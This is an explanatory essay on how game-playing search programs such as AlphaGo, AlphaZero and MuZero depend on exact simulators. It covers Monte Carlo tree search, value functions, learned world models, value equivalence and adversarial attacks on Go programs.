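# How far game-playing search depends on exact simulators, and what learned world models change

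## Games too large to search, and the question about simulators

Programs that play chess, Go and similar board games choose their moves by search, which means examining possible continuations before acting. The best of them play far better than any human, even though no computer could follow every continuation to the end of the game. Search requires a way to work out what each move leads to. For board games, programmers provide this by coding the rules into an exact simulator, a program that takes a state of the game and an action and returns the true next state and outcome. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator, so researchers disagree about how much the success in games depends on it and whether a learned model can replace it. A learned model, or world model, is fitted to experience and predicts what follows from an action.

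### The size of the tree

A game tree has the current position at its root, one branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on until the game ends. Each path from the root to an end is one line of play. If every position offers *b* moves and a game lasts *d* turns, there are about *b*ᵈ lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced DeepMind's AlphaGo, puts *b* at about 250 and *d* at about 150 for Go, against 35 and 80 for chess. That gives Go roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, lines of play, and chess more than 10¹²³. By comparison, the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, according to course notes from the University of Alberta.

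These counts are rough. Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, gets a much larger number in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* because he treats all 361 points of the board as possible moves and lets the game run for 300 turns. He also notes that different move orders often lead to the same position, so a program can merge branches. Exhaustive search is still impractical after merging, because each of the 361 points can be black, white or empty, which allows up to 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷².

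An exhaustive search program would be easy to write. It would label every finished game with its result, then work backwards, giving each earlier position the best label that the player to move can reach. The label at the root would be the outcome under perfect play by both sides. But large games have too many positions to label. A machine that had checked 10¹⁸ lines of play a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶, and each extra turn of lookahead in Go multiplies the work by about 250. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computation needed for an exact solution grows too fast with the size of the problem to be feasible.

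Silver and colleagues describe two ways to shrink the tree. A program can stop at a chosen depth and estimate who will win from there, or it can search only the moves most likely to be good. AlphaGo did both, using neural networks to make the estimates. Both methods still need a simulator, because the program must still determine what position results from each move it searches.

### The terms, in a game with four counters

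Some games are small enough to search completely. In one such game, two players start with four counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The whole game tree has five lines of play.

The state is the number of counters left and whose turn it is. An action is taking one or taking two. The reward is the number a player receives after an action: here +1 for winning, −1 for losing, and 0 for everything before the end. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability, and tossing a coin between one and two is a policy, if a poor one. The value function gives the expected final result from each state, and it depends on how the players will go on to play:

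| Counters left | Value to the player about to move, perfect play | Value if both players toss coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | +1 | +0.25 |

The horizon is the number of steps ahead that a plan or prediction covers. With a horizon of one move, a player facing four counters sees no reward either way, because neither move ends the game. The player therefore uses the value function to compare the resulting states. Taking one leaves the opponent with three counters, and taking two leaves the opponent with two. Both columns of the table rate three as worse for the opponent, so the player should take one. The values in the coin-toss column are wrong for almost every state, but they still lead to the perfect move here. Much of modern game-playing relies on values that are only roughly right, which are enough for a program to choose well if they put the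 moves in the right order.

In general there may be rewards along the way, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a long technical overview of the field, defines the value of a state *s* under a policy as the expected sum

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where the *r*s are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (In a game of known length it can simply be 1.) The value under the best possible policy satisfies a recursive condition, Bellman's equation:

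V\*(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ E[ V\*(s′) ] }.

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state *s′* that follows. In a two-player game, the sign of the next state's value flips at each turn because one side's gain is the other's loss. To evaluate an action it has not tried, a program needs a model, exact or learned, to determine *s′*.

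Reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards by trial and error, can also go without one. A model-free learner would play the counter game thousands of times, keep the average result of taking one and of taking two from each pile, and pick whichever had done better. It would not record that taking two from four leaves two. A model-based learner would record how each action changed the pile, fit a rule to those records, and search with the rule. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the model as an optional part of a learning system. Model-free methods may need a great many trials, according to *Reinforcement Learning*, while a planner with a learned model may apply it to states for which it has no data and get unreliable predictions. For example, a learner that had never seen a pile of three would have to guess about the state that decides the game.

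### Accuracy and cost

People often say that chess and Go have a simulator that is perfect and takes little compute to run. A domain can have either property without the other.

Even in Go, making the simulator accurate took a little work. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead and who owns which territory, which a computer cannot readily do. Go programs therefore use the Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position without judgement, as Jang explained to Dwarkesh Patel. Under these rules the simulator makes no mistakes, however long the game.

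The simulator's speed matters because search calls it repeatedly. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of continuations one path at a time. Each pass from the current position to a new leaf is called a simulation (distinct from the simulator it relies on). In the test matches for *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) allowed AlphaZero 800 simulations per move. If each simulation needs one new step from the simulator, the simulator's share of a move takes under a second at a millisecond per step, but 33 days at an hour per step.

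In physics, a simulator can realistically take an hour per step. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in the journal *Daedalus*, discuss systems, such as turbulent fluids, whose governing equations scientists know and can solve accurately but not quickly. They propose training a neural network to predict the coarse behaviour, such as lift and drag, and skip the detail.

Robot arms have the opposite problem, which Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Simulators of the time modeled enough basic physics for an arm to get started, but they missed what happens when surfaces touch, so the arm still had to practice tasks like screwing on a bottle cap with real bottles. Running such a simulator for longer does not help, because it repeats the same errors.

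If an accurate simulator exists but is slow, engineers can run it in advance and train a faster substitute on its output. Without an accurate simulator, they have to collect training data from the real world, which takes as long as the real events take and costs as much as running them.

Games have other conveniences that are easy to confuse with having an exact simulator. Quanta Magazine identifies two. In chess and Go, both players see the whole position, and a programmer can write down the goal of winning in a line, whereas a self-driving car has to weigh prompt delivery against the law and human life. These conveniences are separate from whether the rules are exact. Poker, for example, hides the opponent's cards, but its rules are as exact as those of chess.

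### The dispute in four steps

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in 2017. According to the University of Alberta notes, it examined thousands of times fewer positions per second against Fan Hui than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match with Garry Kasparov. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that people had long thought Go was beyond the reach of search, and that deep learning had nevertheless "solved" it. He used the word loosely, since none of these programs computed the outcome of Go under perfect play, and *Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which people used an adversarial strategy to beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. But the results still show that a program can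 choose moves at a superhuman level when the game tree is too large to search exhaustively.

The objection is that this kind of search needs an exact simulator, which games provide but most real-world problems do not. DeepMind's own researchers said so. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *MuZero*, a post on the company's site, wrote that systems like AlphaZero rely on being given the rules or an accurate simulator, and that this "makes it difficult to apply them to messy real world problems". Their 2019 paper had named robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as areas where such search could not be directly applied. They were presenting MuZero as a solution, so they had some reason to stress the problem, but others without that interest had already made the same point. Finn told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from "settings where you can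 perfectly simulate the world". The roboticist Gregory Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, observed that AlphaZero has to construct each future board explicitly. He argued that this is trivial in chess but extremely hard for a robot, at a time when video-prediction programs struggled to predict more than a few frames ahead.

DeepMind's MuZero plans without being given the rules. It learns a model from its own play and uses that model to search. Schrittwieser and colleagues reported that it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Until then, search with exact rules had led in board games and model-free learning had led in Atari, but neither did well in the other domain. If one program can plan in both with a learned model, exact rules seem to be convenient for search but not necessary.

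The reply is that the difficulty has moved into learning the model, an objection that predates MuZero in some versions. Stein thought that even generating the data to train a robot to predict what it would see was "hopelessly difficult", and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that there is a huge difference between a true model and a learned one, especially when reality is complex. The survey *World Models* (2026) credits MuZero with superhuman play without being given the rules, but in the same discussion calls the build-up of prediction errors over long horizons a persistent limitation of learned models.

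Two other works from 2026 add detail to the rejoinder, though neither fits it perfectly. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, compared 200 works on world models with what a traditional simulator provides. They found that learned models can replace a simulator in some interactive settings, but still fall short of guaranteeing physical laws and reproducible behaviour over long runs. Of the 163 papers that built a model, only 6 let a user query the state or physical properties of the objects in it. However, the survey deals mainly with models that generate images or scenes, and a planner that only has to rank its moves may not need these capabilities.

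The other case is a team battle game with ten heroes, from a study by Kieto that *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model that had started from 2,000 real games. Every training run without regular checks against the real game collapsed, and no measurement taken inside the model showed the collapse. Retraining the model on the policy's own games added 9.2 points to the real win rate. But the model never captured the timing of spells or how deadly an attack was, and the policy still won by applying pressure across the map, so the gain supports the rejoinder less than it seems to.

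The disagreement is partly over what "difficulty" means. The practical objection is that learning a good enough model takes more data, or more interaction with the real environment, than most domains allow. A stronger objection, drawn from complexity theory, is that finding such a model can itself be intractable. In both cases, much depends on how much of the world the model has to get right. Stein was pessimistic about predicting video, but he had a robot use tree search to plan its route through an unfamiliar building with a model that contained no images. For each edge of the explored area, the model had a learned estimate of the chance that the goal lay beyond it. In simulation, this robot reached its goal much sooner than one that treated all unknown space as empty.

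## What exact rules supply to AlphaZero's search

How accurate a planner's model must be depends on how the search uses it. AlphaZero is a useful example because it applies the rules of the game with a simulator and evaluates the resulting positions with a separate neural network.

### One move, step by step

The network takes a position and outputs a policy prior, which gives each move a probability, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win) for the player about to move. The search starts from a tree that contains only the current position. For every move *a* from a position in the tree, the program stores the prior P(a), the number N(a) of simulations that have taken the move, and the average value Q(a) those simulations found.

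Each simulation begins at the root and works down the tree, taking the move with the highest score at every position. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, compute the score with a version of a formula known as PUCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position and c is a constant. Q(a) favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. The bonus shrinks as a move collects visits and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so a move with a poor first result eventually gets another look.

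When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the expansion step adds that position and runs the network on it once. The program stores the new priors on the moves from that position, which all start with no visits. The backup step then carries the new value back up the path to the root. At each move along the way, the program adds one to the visit count and includes the value in the move's average, flipping the value's sign from one move to the next.

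Suppose 16 simulations have already passed through a position with three candidate moves, and set c to 1 to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The next simulation takes B. Say it reaches a new position that the network rates at +0.50 for the searching player. B's average rises to (5 × 0.20 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.25 and its score to 0.43, so the following simulation takes B again. If the network had rated the position at −0.70, B's average would have dropped to 0.05 and its score to 0.23, and the following simulation would have taken A.

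AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. If the averages stayed at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.10, the formula would give B about 690 of the 800, A about 100 and C seven. In a match the program plays the most visited move, here B. In training it picks at random in proportion to the visits, so its games vary. Visits are a safer guide than averages because a move tried only twice can have a high average by luck. Without the search, the program would have played A, which had twice B's prior.

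The constant c sets how long the prior can outweigh the results. Schrittwieser and colleagues, who kept AlphaZero's settings for board games, start c at 1.25 and raise it slowly as visits accumulate, reaching only 1.29 after 800 simulations. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The programs did best with c near 1/16, where earlier work had used 2. Jones was unsure whether this reflected a peculiarity of the set-up.

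AlphaZero's designers also chose to average the leaf values. The strongest chess engines before AlphaZero used alpha–beta search, which assumes the best reply at every turn and so carries a single leaf's value to the root. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that this also carries a neural network's largest errors to the root, whereas errors tend to cancel in an average over many leaves. But as Jones points out, when the search finds one very strong line, the average at the root may take a great many simulations to reflect it.

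### Where the rules enter

Schrittwieser and colleagues name three places in this search where AlphaZero relies on the rules: moving to the next position, listing the legal moves, and recognising that a game is over. (MuZero has to do all three inside its tree with what it has learned.)

In the example, the simulation followed B to a position that was not yet in the tree, so the simulator had to compute it. In Go, this means placing the stone and removing any stones it captures. The program stores the resulting position for later simulations to reuse, so each simulation needs at most one new step from the simulator. Because every step is exact, a position 40 moves down the tree is as accurate as the one on the board, although the network may still misjudge who is ahead.

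The rules give AlphaZero's search the legal moves in each position. Its chess network spreads its probabilities over 4,672 conceivable moves, of which only about 35 are legal in a typical position. The program sets the probabilities of the illegal moves to zero and scales up the rest. It does this at every position in the tree, so it runs no simulations through illegal moves, and their values never enter the averages the search uses to compare moves.

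When a simulation reaches checkmate or the end of a game of Go, the program backs up the true result instead of the network's estimate. Late in a game, many simulations get that far, so the averages are based partly on true results.

Silver and colleagues list a few smaller uses of the rules. The network's input includes details that matter only because of the rules, such as castling rights and how often a position has occurred. The typical number of legal moves also determines how much random noise the program adds at the root during training to make it try unusual moves. AlphaGo Zero also used the fact that the rules of Go stay the same under rotation and reflection to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero did not, and *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* reports that it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero,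 so the program could do without this knowledge.

Outside the tree, the rules score the games from which the network learns. At the end of each game of self-play, the simulator returns the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + a penalty on large weights.

The squared term pulls the network's value *v* for each position towards *z*, the result of the game. The logarithmic term pulls its move probabilities *p* towards π, the share of search visits each move received. Because the exact rules determine who won, *z* contains no scoring errors. It is still a noisy estimate of how good any one position is, because a player can win from a bad position if the opponent blunders later. The search that produces π also depends on the exact rules.

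The simulator also lets the program return to any position and branch again. All 800 simulations for a move start from the same root, and many pass through the same positions before trying different continuations. A computer can do this because it holds each position in memory. A robot that has pushed a cup off a table cannot restore the scene exactly and try a gentler push, and a company that has raised its prices cannot go back to see what a cut would have done. At best, they could set up a similar situation, but the differences might affect the result. A program with a learned model can branch again by restarting the model, but the branches then contain the model's errors.

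Exact rules also simplify the search's bookkeeping. In Go, the same move from the same position always has the same result, so the tree needs only one branch for each move. The program can also merge branches that reach the same position, and the largest version of AlphaGo Zero kept a table to do this.

### The cost of applying the rules

Older chess programs needed to apply the rules quickly. Deep Blue had 480 special chess chips, each with circuits for generating moves and detecting repeated positions, according to slides from the chip-design conference Hot Chips. Stockfish, the open-source engine that won the 2016 computer championship, ran on ordinary processors but also relied on examining huge numbers of positions. AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish.

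| Program | Positions per second in chess | How it judged a position |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 200 million | hand-written evaluation, built into chips |
| Stockfish, 2018 match | 60 million | hand-written evaluation, in software |
| AlphaZero, 2018 match | 60,000 | neural network |

AlphaZero won 155 games of that 1,000-game match and lost 6. It also beat Stockfish when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and so examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network made up for the difference by concentrating the search on the most promising lines. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) estimate that a human grandmaster considers hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands and the best conventional engines tens of millions.

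These speeds give a rough idea of how much of AlphaZero's time went to applying the rules. Both programs had 44 processor cores, and AlphaZero also had four TPUs, Google's chips for running neural networks. Stockfish took about 17 billionths of a second per position, including both applying the rules and evaluating the result. AlphaZero took about 17 millionths of a second. If AlphaZero's code for the rules were as fast as Stockfish's, applying them would take at most a thousandth of its time. Even code a hundred times slower would take at most a tenth.

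Jones also found from experience that when the network is large, running it takes up most of the time, so speeding up anything else is seldom worth the effort. But a network needing about 500,000 operations per position was enough for perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board, while a large Go network needs about two billion. At the smaller size, the rules and the tree search took up a noticeable share of the running time, so Jones moved both onto the graphics processor and played 32,000 games in parallel.

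AlphaZero depends less than Deep Blue did on being able to apply the rules almost instantly. If each step of the simulator took as long as the network's evaluation, a search would take about twice as long, which would be inconvenient but workable. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that MuZero's search, which uses a neural network both to simulate moves and to evaluate positions, takes about as much computation as AlphaZero's. The exact simulator's accuracy is harder to replace than its speed.

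### How much search adds to the network

DeepMind measured the contribution of search by letting AlphaGo Zero's network play without it, always choosing the move with the highest prior. The measure was the Elo rating, a scale on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to about a 75% chance of winning. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran, with five seconds allowed per move, the ratings were:

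| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Search therefore added 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, that difference implies odds of about 200,000 to one, though the estimate depends on games against players of intermediate strength and nobody could check it directly. The network alone was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. A network can evidently learn much of what search finds. But the exact rules contributed more than those 2,130 points, because the network had learned its move probabilities by imitating searches that used the rules.

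Jones measured how far training can substitute for search during play. Hex suits this test because its board can be any size and an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes, saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, and had some of the snapshots play 9×9 Hex with search trees of between 1 and 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation made up for a roughly fifteenfold cut in computation during play. At that rate, replacing a 512-position search entirely would take about 200 times as much training.

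Jones had expected a given improvement in play to take much less computation during play than in training. Jones's explanation for why the rates are so close is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that could arise. The result comes from one simple game on small boards, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. If a similar rate does hold, a program could do most of its searching in training and make little or no use of a simulator during play. It would still need one in training, since Jones's networks learned from games that used search with exact rules.

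Training has also become much cheaper. Eric Jang told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that, thanks to AI coding tools, what once took DeepMind a research team and millions of dollars now takes "a few thousand dollars of rented compute". In 2020, the open-source program KataGo had already cut the computation needed to train a strong Go player from scratch by a factor of 40. Jang advises beginners to start from records of expert games and add self-play later. He said that a network of about ten layers and under three million parameters, trained on such records, will probably beat most human players without any search. *AutoGo*, Jang's code release, reports that his best model wins 77% of its games against the latest stable version of KataGo.

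### Judging unfinished positions

The rules of a game assign a result only when it is finished. Jang gave Dwarkesh Patel an example from Go in which Black has surrounded a group of white stones so securely that any experienced player would count them as lost. The Tromp–Taylor rules, applied at that moment, would give White points for the stones and the empty space among them. The scoring is exact, but it is correct only if the players continue until Black captures the stones, which may take another hundred moves.

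Chess programmers have worked back from finished games to find the true value of every position with up to six pieces, and of some with seven, and Stockfish can look up the perfect move in those positions. With more pieces, a program has to estimate the value. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, traces the pairing of search with a value function from Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm, which looked two moves ahead, through Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which learned its value function from self-play, to Deep Blue and AlphaGo. Deep Blue's designers tried to write the value function by hand. According to the Hot Chips slides, they aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books and terms for every known weakness of computer players, and they left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared.

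The original AlphaGo used the simulator to help evaluate positions. It averaged the network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from the position to the end, which in Go can take hundreds of extra steps. AlphaGo Zero dropped these quick games and relied on the network alone, and it was much stronger. Jang also left them out and found that his program ran much faster. The most successful Go programs thus came to use the exact rules less and the learned value function more.

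This makes the program only as reliable as its value function. Jang told Dwarkesh Patel that no human strategy seems able to beat the kind of play AlphaGo's design aims at, but trained programs do not always reach that standard. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that was trained solely to defeat KataGo and won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The program was not a good Go player in general. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

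KataGo's simulator made no mistakes in these games. Its search could have found the capture by following the right line far enough, but the network did little to guide the search toward that line and rated the positions along it as safe. Averaging did not correct this, because the network misjudged all positions of this kind in the same direction. More search helped only somewhat, and the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move.

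Later attempts to fix the weakness changed the network. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences, each against an adversary newly trained to beat it. The adversaries won 91% of games against a KataGo trained on hand-made examples of the attack, 81% against one that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. Some of the defences stopped the older attacks, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were still variations on the surrounded ring, which even the networks trained on examples of it had not learned to judge.

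## How MuZero learns a model and searches in it

KataGo lost to the adversary because its value function was wrong, even though its simulator was exact. DeepMind's MuZero learns its simulator as well as its value function, so it can have errors in both. It keeps AlphaZero's tree search almost unchanged, but inside the tree it simulates moves with a neural network instead of the game's rules. The network only has to predict the rewards, values and likely moves that the search uses to compare continuations, and doesn't have to reproduce the board.

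### Three learned functions

Schrittwieser and colleagues divide the network into three functions and train them together.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, h | recent observations | latent state s⁰ |
| Dynamics, g | latent state sᵏ⁻¹ and action aᵏ | predicted reward rᵏ and next latent state sᵏ |
| Prediction, f | latent state sᵏ | policy pᵏ and value vᵏ |

The prediction function has the same role as AlphaZero's network, but its input is a latent state instead of a board. The dynamics function replaces the simulator.

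A latent state is an array of numbers. In Go it has 256 layers the size of the board, about 92,000 numbers, and in Atari it has 256 layers of 6×6, about 9,200. The designers didn't assign meanings to these numbers, so after a capture in Go, for example, the latent state doesn't have to show which points are now empty.

The representation function takes recent history as well as the current position. In Go and shogi it receives the last eight boards, and in chess the last 100, because some draws depend on earlier moves that the current board does not show. In Atari it receives the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, because an action may have no visible effect at first. The dynamics function always gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot represent chance events such as dice rolls, which the designers left to later work.

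### One move through the search

To choose a move in Go, MuZero runs h on the last eight boards to get the latent state at the root, then runs f on that state to get its value and a prior for each move. The real game is still available at this point, so MuZero can remove illegal moves from the prior, as AlphaZero does.

Each simulation then works down from the root, using AlphaZero's score to choose moves. Along paths that earlier simulations have explored, the program looks up the latent states it stored. When the simulation reaches a move that none has tried from that state, AlphaZero would call its simulator. MuZero instead gives the dynamics function g the latent state and a 19×19 grid with a one at the chosen point and zeros everywhere else. The function returns a new latent state, f supplies its priors and value, and the program carries the value back up the path.

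Inside the search tree, MuZero has no list of legal moves. Its policy could favour an illegal one, but illegal moves never occur in the games it learns from, and Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly stops predicting them. MuZero also is not told when a game has ended, so a simulation can continue past checkmate into latent states that correspond to no position. Training treats a finished game as a state that never changes, so the network should keep predicting the same result however far the simulation goes. MuZero backs up this predicted result, whereas AlphaZero would back up the true one.

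Atari games award points along the way, so the backup has to include predicted rewards. Say a simulation takes two actions, g predicts 10 points for the first and none for the second, and f gives the last state a value of 50. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari, the estimate for the whole path is

10 + 0.997 × 0 + 0.997² × 50 = 59.7.

An average as large as 59.7 would outweigh the bonus for moves with a high prior or few visits, so the program rescales the averages to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has found in the tree so far. If those were 40 and 80, 59.7 would become 0.49.

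After the search, MuZero uses the visit counts to choose a move and plays it in the real game. It then encodes the new observation and starts another search, so errors in the predicted latent states do not carry over from one real move to the next.

### One training step

The program stores the games it plays, along with the visit counts from each search. For a training step it picks a stored position, say one with Black to move in a Go game that Black went on to win. It runs h on that position, then applies g five times, once for each of the next five moves in the game. This gives six latent states, s⁰ to s⁵, and f produces a policy and a value from each. Only s⁰ is computed directly from a real observation, so the other five must carry forward the information f uses to make its predictions.

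Training adjusts all three functions at once to reduce the loss

l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rᵏ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vᵏ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to K = 5. Each of the first three terms measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the last penalises large weights θ.

| Prediction | Target in board games | Target in Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rᵏ | none; the program omits this term | uₖ, the points the game awarded at that step |
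| Value vᵏ | zₖ, the final result of the game | zₖ, the next ten rewards plus the search's value ten steps later, all discounted |
| Policy pᵏ | πₖ, each move's share of the visits in the search at that position | the same |

In the example, the value target is +1 for each position with Black to move and −1 for each with White to move. The results and rewards come from the real game, so they contain no model error. The visit shares come from MuZero's own searches, which used the learned model, so mistakes in the model can get into the policy targets. They can also get into the Atari target through the search value that completes it.

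The loss does not compare the hidden states s¹ through s⁵ with anything. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes this and calls the result a deliberately misspecified model, kept correct for values even where it is wrong about observations. The dynamics function g learns indirectly, through errors in the predictions made from those states. If the value predicted from s³ is too high, training corrects f, h, and the three applications of g that led to s³. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero for a million steps, with 2,048 positions per step. They used 16 TPUs for training and another 1,000 to play the games.

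### What MuZero is still given

MuZero uses no knowledge of the rules inside its search tree, but it still gets exact information outside the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues' claim that it plays without any knowledge of the rules is therefore true only of the search.

| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Position before each real move | exact | exact |
| Legal moves at the root | exact | exact |
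| Next position inside the tree | exact | learned |
| Legal moves inside the tree | exact | learned |
| End of the game inside the tree | exact | learned |
| Result of each finished game | exact | exact |
| Encoding of boards and moves | designed by hand | designed by hand |

The encoding contains a fair amount of knowledge about each board game. In chess, the program encodes each move for g as eight 8×8 grids, which mark the square the piece leaves, the square it reaches and any promotion, so the network does not have to learn that chess has squares or that a move takes a piece from one square to another. The designers also built in the fact that board games have no rewards before the end. For Atari, the program gets only the screen images and a choice of 18 actions, without any information about what the actions do.

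MuZero still needs an exact simulator to run every game of self-play, because something has to apply the moves and decide who won. It uses the simulator once for each move it plays, whereas AlphaZero may also use it for 800 steps of search to choose the move. But MuZero has to play a very large number of real games to learn its model.

### Value equivalence

A model that never learns to reproduce the board can still support good planning if it is right about values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Their definition uses one step of lookahead. Given a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the lookahead value of a state s is

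T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where π picks the action a and s′ is the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they give the same answer for every policy and function in those sets. Adding policies or functions leaves fewer models that qualify, and in the limit only a perfect model of the environment remains.

*Proper Value Equivalence*, a later paper by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), relaxed the requirement. A model is "proper" value equivalent if it gives each policy in a given set its true value function. Many models can pass this test, even when the set contains every possible policy. In a small four-room grid world, the researchers found one that often predicted diagonal moves, which the real environment does not allow. Its errors balanced out, so every policy still had its true value.

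The game from the first section, in which players take one or two counters and whoever takes the last one wins, shows how a model can leave things out. If each counter is painted red or blue but the rules don't depend on colour, a model could recolour the pile at random after every turn without affecting the value of any policy that also doesn't depend on colour. A search with this model would still find the right move from a pile of four, which is to take one counter. Grimm and colleagues prove the general version, in which a state splits into a part that determines the values and a part that does not, and a model may change the second part in any way.

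A latent state for this game could leave out the size of the pile. Under perfect play, the player to move loses whenever the number of counters is a multiple of three, so a model that tracked only the remainder after dividing by three would be enough to find the best move from any pile. However, its values would be right only for perfect play. If both players choose moves by coin toss, a pile of one is worth +1 to the player about to move and a pile of four is worth +0.25, but this model would give them the same value because both leave a remainder of one. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on which policies it has to evaluate.

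The condition for safe planning is that the model gives the right value to every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in such a model is also the best policy in the real environment. If even one deterministic policy is missing from the set, the guarantee fails, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. (Their theorems cover a single decision-maker, but the same problem arises in a game for two.)

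Suppose both players took one counter at every turn in all the training games. A model in which "take two" also removes only one counter would predict every result in those games correctly. With two counters left, it would predict that either move leaves one for the opponent to take and win, when taking two actually wins immediately. Running more simulations would not reveal the error, because every simulation would use the same wrong transition.

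MuZero has no guarantee against this kind of failure. Grimm and colleagues show, for a slightly simplified version of its loss, that training reduces a bound on the model's error for only one policy, the one currently playing the games. When they added a second value loss for policies from earlier in training, the median score across 57 Atari games improved slightly. In practice, MuZero also adds noise to its moves during self-play, so its training data includes some of the alternatives.

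He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how far trained models meet the standard. They trained 80 MuZero agents on two simple control problems and the Atari game Breakout, then compared each model's predicted rewards with the real ones. The models became less accurate as the policy being evaluated differed more from the one that had gathered the data. The policy prior reduced the effect of these errors by steering the search towards actions for which the model was more accurate, but this also limits how much the search can improve on the policy.

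### Results in 2019

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it was slightly stronger, even though it used a smaller network for each position in the search tree, with 16 residual blocks (the network's repeated units) against AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that each use of the dynamics function adds to the analysis already stored in the latent state. AlphaZero's network instead analyses each new board from scratch. MuZero's play in Go also remained strong when it had much longer to search than in training.

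Having to learn the rules handicapped MuZero more in some games than in others. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022) mention in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* that AlphaZero learns faster than MuZero in chess but more slowly in Go.

Researchers rate Atari programs on a scale where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is that of a human tester. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which was model-free. MuZero did better than R2D2 in 42 of the games and used about half as many frames of play. Despite this high median, it scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753, and did worse than random play in *Skiing*.

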